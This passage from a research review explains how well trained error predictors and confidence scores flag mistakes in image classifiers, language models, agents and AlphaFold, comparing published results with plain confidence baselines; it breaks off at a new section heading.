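| Camelyon17 (tissue), same hospitals | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 14.3 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 28.2 |
| iWildCam (wildlife), same cameras | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 7.0 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 10.0 |

ConfidNet halved the error rate of plain confidence on tissue from familiar hospitals and did slightly better than plain confidence at the new one. On wildlife photographs, it more than doubled the error rate, although its original results were positive on every dataset. The hint method matched the best score on CIFAR-10, one of its original datasets, but did worse than plain confidence on all the other tests in the table.

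A third trained method, DeepGamblers, had the lowest error rate on familiar hospitals, at 0.4%, but its error rate at the new hospital was 21.8%, compared with 14.3% for plain confidence. An error predictor can evidently learn patterns that hold at some hospitals but lead to wrong predictions at others.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat simple confidence scores, with or without dropout, across a realistic range of failures. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar images did best when test images came from completely different datasets, but simple confidence scores usually beat them when the images differed less from the training data.

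The comparison with dropout also explains part of ConfidNet's original success. ConfidNet ranked errors better than dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as Corbière and colleagues had reported. But averaging with dropout made the classifier more accurate, and this gain outweighed the weaker ranking.

Some published gains may also come from rounding errors in the baseline. A modern network's confidence is often so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, which leaves the most confident answers tied. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 with standard 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. This 0.09 difference is far larger than any of ConfidNet's AUROC gains in the earlier table.

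This study is strong evidence against assuming that a trained error predictor will work on a new dataset, but it tested the trained methods only on fairly small, older networks, so the results don't show how they would perform with a vision transformer. The results for Camelyon17 were also volatile, even when averaged over ten runs.

### Learning from attacked images

A more recent approach trains a separate large network to predict another network's errors. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, call the two networks the mentor and the mentee. The mentor receives the same image as the mentee and predicts whether the mentee's answer is right. Training the mentor to also reproduce the mentee's category probabilities improved its predictions.

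The mentor trains on images that the mentee never trained on, but the mentee gets few of these wrong. One mentee was right on 97% of CIFAR-10 test images, so it misclassifies only about 210 of the 7,000 images used to train its mentor. Han and Zhang therefore created more errors with four kinds of corruption and four kinds of adversarial attack. An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to the pixels, chosen to push the classifier towards a wrong answer.

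Han and Zhang scored each mentor by averaging the share of right answers it recognised and the share of wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%. Mentors trained on errors from attacked images were the best at predicting other types of error. On CIFAR-10, a mentor trained only on images from one attack scored 74.3% on average across ordinary, corrupted and attacked images. Training on all nine types of error raised this to only 78.4%. When they let the attack change the pixels eight times as much, the mentor's score fell to chance.

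The table compares the paper's best mentor, trained on one kind of attack, with other methods on ImageNet photographs. The cut-off of 0.7 for plain confidence was the best of the three tested.

| Test images | Plain confidence | ConfidNet | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 67.8% | 73.3% |
| Corrupted (average of four types) | 73.2% | 61.5% | 69.0% |
| Attacked (average of four types) | 56.1% | 56.4% | 71.6% |
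| Average of all nine types | 65.1% | 59.3% | 70.4% |

The mentor has the highest overall average, but only because of the attacked images. Plain confidence predicted errors better than the mentor on ordinary photographs, on all four kinds of corruption and on one of the four attacks. Attacks often make a classifier confident in a wrong answer, so its confidence is a poor guide there. The mentor was also trained on attacked images, while the confidence score needs no training. The mentor is clearly useful when attacks are expected, but these results favour plain confidence for ordinary photographs.

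On images of colorectal tissue, the mentor did better even without attacks, scoring 88.5% compared with 72.5% for plain confidence. Plain confidence scored 53.0% with a cut-off of 0.5, 62.8% with 0.7 and 72.5% with 0.9, so a higher cut-off might have narrowed the gap.

Mentors trained on the errors of a ResNet50, an older design, also did almost as well at predicting the errors of a vision transformer, and vice versa. The two networks fail on many of the same images. Of 2,786 ordinary ImageNet test images that the transformer got wrong, the ResNet50 also got 2,225 wrong. A mentor may therefore learn mostly which images are hard for any network, and less about the particular weaknesses of the one it monitors.

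Han and Zhang also trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This prevents the mentor from predicting that every answer is right, but it makes the outputs overstate the chance of error when the mentee is usually right. Suppose a mentor's outputs are calibrated on such a balanced set, and it gives a new image a 90% chance of error. If the mentee is wrong on only 3% of images, the true chance is about 22%. The outputs are still useful for ranking images by chance of error, but they need recalibrating before they can be used as probabilities.

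### Comparisons from 2026

The newest work still uses plain confidence as the baseline. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and finds that more elaborate scores rarely detect errors better in careful evaluations. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best in every setting.

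*ShiftGuard* combined confidence scores with a measure of how far an image's features lie from those of familiar images. The distance carried some information about errors, but the combination detected errors less well than confidence alone. This was a single run with one classifier, so it's weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with the larger comparison by Jaeger and colleagues.

Testing each image in several altered versions has given a more promising result. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) averages the probability a model gives the true category over 18 alterations of an image, then uses that average to predict which images the model will classify correctly when unaltered but get wrong under other changes. When those changes were mild, flagging a tenth of the images by this average caught 49% of the failures in one set of tests and 26% in another.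 Flagging by the model's confidence on the unaltered image caught 41% and 21%. The average requires the correct label, so it can find fragile images in a labelled collection but can't be applied directly to a new photograph.

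## Experiments that train language models to judge their own answers

An error predictor can learn more from a language model than from an image classifier. A language model can answer the same training question many times, producing many right and wrong answers, and can state its confidence in each one. The training methods tried since 2022 usually improve calibration greatly on familiar kinds of question, but calibration often fails on different kinds. The methods are also less effective at teaching models to rank right answers above wrong ones.

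### Forecasting success before answering

Two experiments from 2022 set the pattern for later work, though the models they used are now long out of date. In one, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). They had the model answer each training question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know" to the training data. The forecast that minimizes log loss on those copies is 2/3, the fraction of the model's answers that were right.

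One version trained only on trivia questions, and another trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and short Python programs. Neither trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. AUROC here measures how well the forecasts rank questions the model usually gets right above the others.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
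|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On trivia, the forecasts were very well calibrated. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia still ranked questions well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version that had seen arithmetic. On story completion, it gave nearly every question a low chance of success. This resulted in a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 every time.

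Training on four tasks instead of one also helped on GSM8K, which was new to both versions, but the forecasts there went from mostly too low to too high. Four tasks are very few from which to learn how accuracy varies between tasks.

The forecasts did change sensibly in response to some information absent from the training data. In one example, the model forecast an 18% chance that it would correctly name the US state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When the prompt included an encyclopaedia article containing the answer, the forecast rose to 78%.

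### Stating confidence in words

The other early experiment, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" after its answer to an arithmetic question. The training target was GPT-3's average accuracy on questions of the same type, rather than whether that particular answer was right. Questions of the same type share an operation, a number of digits and a number format.

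The training set covered addition, subtraction and related tasks. It had 109 types of question with about 100 questions each, so there were roughly 10,000 examples but at most 109 different targets. The targets were also rather noisy, because 100 questions are only enough to measure an accuracy of 50% to within about 10 percentage points.

This design avoids the reference class problem by choosing the group of questions in advance. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce poor labels. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might be labeled with low confidence because GPT-3 usually fails at multiplying two-digit numbers.

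Training on the group targets can penalise a model for judging individual answers correctly. Suppose GPT-3 answers two questions of the same type and gets one right. The target for each answer is 0.5, so training would penalise a model that gave the right answer a confidence of 1 and the wrong one a confidence of 0. The researchers stopped training after about 2,700 examples because the model's Brier score on individual answers had stopped improving, although its confidences were still moving closer to the group averages.

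They then tested the model on two new sets of questions. One has 16 types of question with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The other has 71 types, mostly on multiplication and division. The calibration error in the table is similar to the ECE, but its bins hold equal numbers of answers.

| Source of the confidence | Brier score, several right answers | Calibration error, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication etc. | Calibration error, multiplication etc. |
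|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words, trained on group accuracy | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", trained on single marks | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| One constant for all questions | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Training on group accuracy gave the best results on questions with several right answers and the worst on multiplication and division. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training types but 65% on the types with several right answers, so its confidence had to rise sharply to match. On multiplication and division, accuracy was closer to its level in training, and giving the same confidence for every question worked about as well as training on group accuracy.

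Lin and colleagues conclude that the stated confidence generalises reasonably well, but the evidence is mixed because the ranking of the methods reverses between two sets of arithmetic questions. They also trained a simple regression on the operation, the number of digits and the number format. On questions with several right answers, it scored 0.297, almost the same as the 0.290 of a GPT-3 version that chose among five levels of confidence. On multiplication and division, that GPT-3 version did clearly better, scoring 0.127 against the regression's 0.177, so it had learned more than those visible features.

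### Fine-tuning on graded answers

Later researchers mostly returned to grading individual answers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) graded about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets. They used the graded answers to train open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to estimate the chance that a given answer is right. They then tested the models on MMLU exam questions, both with and without the multiple-choice options.

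In the simplest design, a small network takes the features from the language model's last layer as input, and the language model stays fixed. The other designs also adjust the language model through a small number of added weights. This worked better, especially on questions without answer options.

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model for its confidence, and adding more answers helped less after about 5,000. Measuring accuracy to within 5 points takes 385 graded answers per group, so 1,000 are enough for only two or three groups. That is too few to measure the model's accuracy in each subject, so fine-tuning must have relied largely on features the model had already learned from ordinary text.

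Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the trained models judged the answers or just the difficulty of the questions. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, so only the question could help predict the mark. A model trained on this data did about as well as the design with fixed features, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. The trained models' skill therefore comes partly from recognising hard questions and partly from comparing the answer with the question.

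Adding a training penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions greatly improved calibration but barely improved discrimination. The average ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.108, which means the confidences matched actual accuracy much more closely. The AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716, so the confidences were still almost as poor at picking out errors.

Methods without training also tended to do well at either calibration or ranking answers, but not both. Sampling ten answers and counting how many agree in meaning could give good calibration but ranked answers poorly. Stated confidence ranked them better but was badly calibrated, even after temperature scaling.

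### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a probe's success depends heavily on where in the response it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most informative place is the word "Hartford", not the end of the sentence. The table compares probes with the best of several scores that need no training, such as the lowest probability among the answer's words.

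| Model and questions | Best untrained score | Probe at the end of the response | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

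These gains in AUROC are much larger than most reported for image classifiers. But each probe was tested on the same kind of question it had trained on. When the researchers moved probes between ten datasets, the probes rarely beat the untrained scores, even under a generous measure that counts a reversed ranking as a success (an AUROC of 0.3 becomes 0.7). The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that call for the same skill, such as two sets of factual questions.

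The probes also had trouble identifying questions on which the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer. Orgad and colleagues had each model answer every trivia question 30 times and trained probes to recognise the pattern of answers. The AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those with a repeated wrong answer. Repeated sampling doesn't reveal these errors either, because the answers mostly agree.

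Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, probed six models before they had written any of the answer. Their method takes the average activation over questions that the model later gets right, $\mu_1$, and the average over those it gets wrong, $\mu_0$. The score for a new question with activation $h$ is its position along the line between the two averages:

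$$\text{score} = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_0+\mu_1)$$

They trained this probe on trivia and compared it with the model's stated confidence and with predictors that used an unrelated text-analysis model to process the question. One of those outside predictors did slightly better than the probe on trivia. On new subjects, the probe's AUROC was higher, by 0.05 to 0.18 on questions about which country a city is in and by 0.10 to 0.22 on famous people's birth years. The probe also did much better on simple sums.

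None of the methods could predict success on GSM8K, where each problem takes several steps. Training a probe on as few as 160 graded trivia questions made it useful for factual subjects, and 2,560 questions worked as well as 48,540, but the probe's predictions on GSM8K stayed near chance no matter how many trivia questions were used.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem, gets a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This reward doesn't penalize wild guesses, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0.

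Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after each answer and subtracted its Brier score from the reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, stating a confidence of $p$ gives the highest expected reward, which is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

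Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could get a higher reward, 0, by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They tested it on more HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. The separate error predictor in the table is a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned to judge the answers of the model trained with the usual reward.

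| Training and source of the confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, new datasets | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Usual reward, separate error predictor | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

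The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. However, the plain probability of the answer, which needs no training on confidence, was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones on that dataset, as measured by AUROC.

The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but most of that improvement did not require the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 62% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.24.

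Calibration may also have been unusually easy to learn on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third. The training data therefore contained three large groups of questions that probably had very different chances of success, and the model could tell them apart by looking for the missing facts.

On the new datasets, the reward had a clearer advantage in ranking, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the probability of the answer. But stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, which Damani and colleagues call high.

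The new reward compared less well when the model was trained on mathematics. On familiar problems, its AUROC was 0.67, against 0.78 for the separate error predictor, and both had an ECE of 0.10. On other subjects, the new reward again had the higher AUROC, at 0.60 against 0.55. Fine-tuning the model on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty before the reward training also raised its AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, but cut its accuracy on other subjects from about 51% to 44%.

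### Whether a model has special access to its own errors

A model may be well suited to judging its own answers, because its network might contain information about its errors that no other model has. Researchers can test this by training the model that produced the answers and a second model on the same record of which answers were right and wrong. If the first model has such information, it should learn to predict its errors better than the second does.

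A model often judges its own answers no better than another model does. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was better at judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B was. Xiao, Patil and colleagues ran a larger test with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026). When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Qwen also scores higher on MMLU, the exam questions they used, so it was probably more likely to know the right answer.

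To remove that advantage, Xiao and colleagues hid the answers and asked only whether a model would succeed on a given question. After training, Llama and Qwen predicted Llama's success about equally well, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%. However, Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked just as well. The comparison therefore can't show much about whether a model has special access to its own abilities.

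More generally, such tests could miss special access because different language models, like different image classifiers, often fail on the same questions. Special access could help only on the questions where the models differ. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on complete test sets. In mathematics, probes that read another model's activations did as well as probes that read the model's own. On factual questions, the model's own activations had at most a small advantage.

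Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same size with different training data and trained each to forecast its own chance of answering a question correctly. On 650 trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average forecast was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On 826 questions that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. The forecasts therefore contained some information specific to each model, but differences of 5 to 7 percentage points are small given that, in each set, one model got every question right and the other got none.

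Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their errors, have mostly found that a model has no advantage over other models in predicting itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions from their own past records had an average correlation of 0.19 with their later behaviour. Predictions by an outside model that read the same records had an average correlation of 0.28. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models trained on each other's records did as well as models trained on their own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a self-prediction advantage for one pair of models but no consistent advantage.

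*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is the main exception. It found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. Models may therefore have some special access to themselves, but for predicting errors, this appears to matter less than having a capable judge and a good record of past answers.

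### Pooling the records of many models

If special access matters little, one error predictor can learn from the graded answers of many models. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on eight models' graded MMLU answers, each labeled with the name of the model that gave it. They compared it with predictors that were each trained on a single model's graded answers.

| Model whose answers are judged | AUROC, single record | AUROC, eight records | ECE, single record | ECE, eight records |
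|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

The pooled predictor ranked answers better than the single-record predictors in almost every case, even for Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data. The single-record predictors for the last two models were trained on those models' own records.

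The eight models answered the same exam questions, so pooling their records gave about eight times as many graded answers as a single record but still covered the same 57 subjects. This limited how well the predictor transferred to trivia. It separated right answers from wrong ones as well as a predictor trained on trivia did (AUROC 0.896 versus 0.895), but its probabilities were less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 versus 0.023). Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 graded answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031.

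The opposite happened with probes on GSM8K, where the ranking itself failed to transfer. Exam questions and trivia both mostly test factual knowledge, so the same signs of a doubtful answer probably apply to each. When two tasks share these signs, a few hundred marked answers are enough to repair the calibration, but they must come from the new task.

### Internal signals and stated confidence

A model's activations can contain more information than its stated confidence. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions, and it answered 75.5% correctly. The model gave an answer and a confidence, then judged whether its answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and 15 of the 755 right ones.

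The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the line break directly after the answer, before the text that asks for a check. The probe predicted the model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answer with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of other information, which included stated confidence. That verdict misses two thirds of the errors, so the 0.986 does not mean that the probe detects errors almost perfectly. For predicting whether the first answer was right, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.74 and the probability of the answer 0.76.

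One of their results does concern real correctness. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's outputs predicted this no better than chance. The effect is modest, but it agrees with an earlier test in which Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

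These findings are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues because Kumaran and colleagues compare a model's activations with its own outputs, while Xiao and colleagues compare one model with another. Gemma's activations could contain signs that an answer is doubtful that are missing from its stated confidence, and another model that reads the same question and answer could contain the same signs. The findings would conflict only if activations regularly predicted a model's errors better than an equally capable outside judge could. The probes in *Masked by Consensus* show little sign of that on complete test sets.

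### Calibration without an error predictor

Some language models are well calibrated even though nobody trained them to be. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured this by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

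Base models are trained only to predict the next piece of text. In over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models passed this test when they answered directly. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

The explanation is closely related to the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues that any miscalibration an error predictor could find can also be used to improve the model. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the answer's probability to 60% would reduce the average log loss by about 0.02. Base models are trained to reduce log loss, so training should remove errors like this when they are easy to correct.

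To make this correction, the network has to adjust its probabilities from the first word onwards. It therefore needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up at each answer before it starts writing. From this condition, Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions, and their experiments largely confirmed them:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, whether they reply in a word or a sentence.
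- Later training with other objectives, such as rewards or human preferences, can break calibration, because those objectives don't penalise miscalibration in the same way. In one family of models, the base model and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further on preferences was much worse.
- Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, because the model can't yet estimate its final answer when it starts.

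Reasoning didn't always make models overconfident, since base models that reasoned step by step on GSM8K were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples disagreed with it.

This result doesn't make error predictors unnecessary. Nearly all the models people use have had later training, and most now reason before they answer. Computing the confidence also takes many samples, and the test covers each dataset as a whole, not each topic within it.

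### Long tasks

Models now often work as agents, taking dozens of steps with software tools to complete one task. A single step is hard to judge because there may be many good ways to continue. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore trains agents to state at every step the chance that the whole task will succeed, based on everything that has happened so far.

Data for training a model to judge multi-step runs are scarce. A run of 50 steps contains 50 stated confidences but is graded only once, as a success or failure, so it provides much less evidence than 50 graded questions. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that each run also requires model calls, tool use and often human grading. Its method uses a small error predictor based on summary features of the whole run, such as how uncertain the early steps were and how the confidence changed.

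Without such training, agents can be badly overconfident. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents completed 30.8% of a set of long tasks, but their average stated confidence was 77.1% halfway through and 65.0% at the end. The ECE was 0.463 halfway through and 0.342 at the end. Both times, it almost exactly equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so confidence was too high at nearly every level. Lowering all the confidences would fix most of that error but would not improve how runs were ranked by confidence. The ranking was also consistently worse halfway through than at the end, when a warning comes too late to save the run.

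## Error predictors in working systems

Several widely used systems include a trained error predictor that people rely on. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, gives a confidence score to every part of a structure. Segment Anything, which outlines objects in photographs, predicts how good each outline is. In machine translation, quality estimators score translations without a correct version to compare them with. These systems are the strongest evidence that error prediction can work, and their tasks differ from classification in ways that help explain why it works for them.

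### How AlphaFold scores a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts that shape from the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins. It also gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. According to *Fold or flop*, the public AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predicted structures with these scores.

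A score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the residue is right. It is a prediction of the residue's LDDT, a graded measure of agreement with the experimental structure. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains the calculation, which uses distances in ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide):

1. In the experimental structure, find the atoms within a set radius of the residue, usually 15 Å.
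2. Compare each of these distances with the same distance in the predicted structure.
3. Work out what share of the distances agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å.
4. Average the four shares.

Suppose 40 atoms lie within the radius, and 20 of the distances agree to within 0.5 Å, 28 to within 1 Å, 34 to within 2 Å and 38 to within 4 Å. The shares are 50%, 70%, 85% and 95%, which average 75%, so the residue's LDDT is 75.

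LDDT measures local accuracy because it compares distances between nearby atoms. If AlphaFold folds both halves of a protein correctly but misplaces them relative to each other, most residues can still score highly.

In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the error predictor as a small network that takes the main network's final features for each residue as input. It learned to predict LDDT while the main network was learning to predict structures. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.76. The best-fitting line was almost exactly the line on which the two scores are equal, with a predicted score of 80 corresponding to an actual score of about 79.

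In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.73 between AlphaFold's confidence scores and its actual accuracy across 2.76 million residues. The scores are close to correct on average, but they account for only about 53% of the variation in accuracy between residues.

Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Although pLDDT was not trained to find these regions, low scores identified them with an AUROC of 0.897, about as well as the best specialised methods. A separate AlphaFold output, trained to predict which residues an experiment could locate, reached 0.921.

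### Training the confidence output of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. It starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in many small steps. It is trained on one step at a time, so training doesn't produce a finished structure to compare with the experimental one.

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, used a "rollout" to train the model's confidence output. During training, the model also generates a complete structure, in larger steps than usual. The confidence output is then trained on the differences between this structure and the experimental one. It scores each atom separately. It also predicts the error in the relative positions of different parts, which can reveal a misplaced section that pLDDT would miss.

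Repeated runs give different structures, and the model normally produces 25 and keeps the one with the highest confidence. For antibodies bound to their targets, the chosen structures kept improving as the number of runs with new random starting points rose to 1,000. Choosing from more candidates helps only if the confidence can separate better structures from worse ones. Predictions for most other kinds of molecule did not improve as much.

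### Confident errors in AlphaFold

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with recent crystal structures. They aligned each prediction with the experimental structure and measured the distance between the predicted and experimental positions of each residue's central carbon atom.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Errors above 2 Å |
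|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Errors were clearly larger where confidence was lower. But 86% of the residues were in the top confidence band (90 and above), so that band contained about two thirds of all the errors above 2 Å. Checking only the residues below 90 would miss most of them.

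Not all of these errors are failures of the error predictor. Proteins are flexible, and in pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals, 5% of atoms differed in position by more than 2 Å. Some of the remaining errors arose because whole sections were bent or misplaced, which pLDDT is not meant to detect. Correcting for such distortion reduced the typical error of a whole structure from 1.0 to 0.4 Å.

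Terwilliger and colleagues also examined side chains, the parts of each residue that stick out from the chain and often bind to drugs. Of the side chains in residues with a pLDDT score above 70, 20% differed from the published structure and at least 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. AlphaFold 2 bases pLDDT on the central carbon atom of each residue, so the score only indirectly predicts the side-chain accuracy that a chemist needs when fitting a drug into a protein.

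The scores are least reliable for fold-switching proteins, which can take two quite different shapes. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 of them in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. One method runs AlphaFold 2 on small clusters of related sequences to make it more likely to produce alternative shapes. About 30% of the resulting structures matched neither known shape, but the proportion was nearly 70% among those ranked highest by confidence, so choosing by confidence made the selection worse.

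The small clusters are unusual inputs, which may have made the scores less reliable, but Chakravarty and colleagues saw a similar trend with standard settings. A more likely cause is that fold-switching proteins are rare. All 92 pairs of shapes were in the training data of OpenFold, a model built like AlphaFold 2, but that dataset has more than 130,000 chains. An error predictor could be wrong about every fold-switching protein and still have almost the same average error in training.

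### Comparing AlphaFold's scores with outside judges

CASP is a contest, held every two years, to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public. It also tests how well teams estimate the accuracy of predictions. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, compared the confidence scores of 54 groups on 93 protein domains, the compact units that make up proteins. All the best groups used AlphaFold 3, whose scores were more accurate than AlphaFold 2's. One group appeared to improve on AlphaFold 3's scores, but its lead disappeared after the assessors removed three domains.

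Crystallographers can use the scores to give less weight to the doubtful parts of a predicted structure when they fit it to experimental data. On a measure of how much a structure helps with this fitting, AlphaFold 3's predictions averaged 13.0 without weighting, 16.3 when the assessors weighted each residue by its score, and 17.6 when they weighted each atom by its score. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that both major crystallography software packages now convert pLDDT into estimates of uncertainty.

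Fadini and colleagues also compared AlphaFold 3's scores with those of separate error predictors, on the residues where protein chains touch. AlphaFold 3's scores were among the best, even though many of the separate error predictors could compare many teams' predictions of the same protein. The AlphaFold 3 scores were less accurate as measures of how well the chains fitted together, which LDDT does not fully capture.

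In another test, separate methods had to choose the five best of up to 8,040 AlphaFold 2 structures for each target. Most of them chose better than AlphaFold 2's own scores did for single chains and complexes of identical chains, but AlphaFold 2's scores did better for complexes of different chains. Even the best selection for each target had a true rank of 147th on average for overall shape, which left much room for improvement. The rank somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many of the structures were nearly identical.

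### Choosing between outlines

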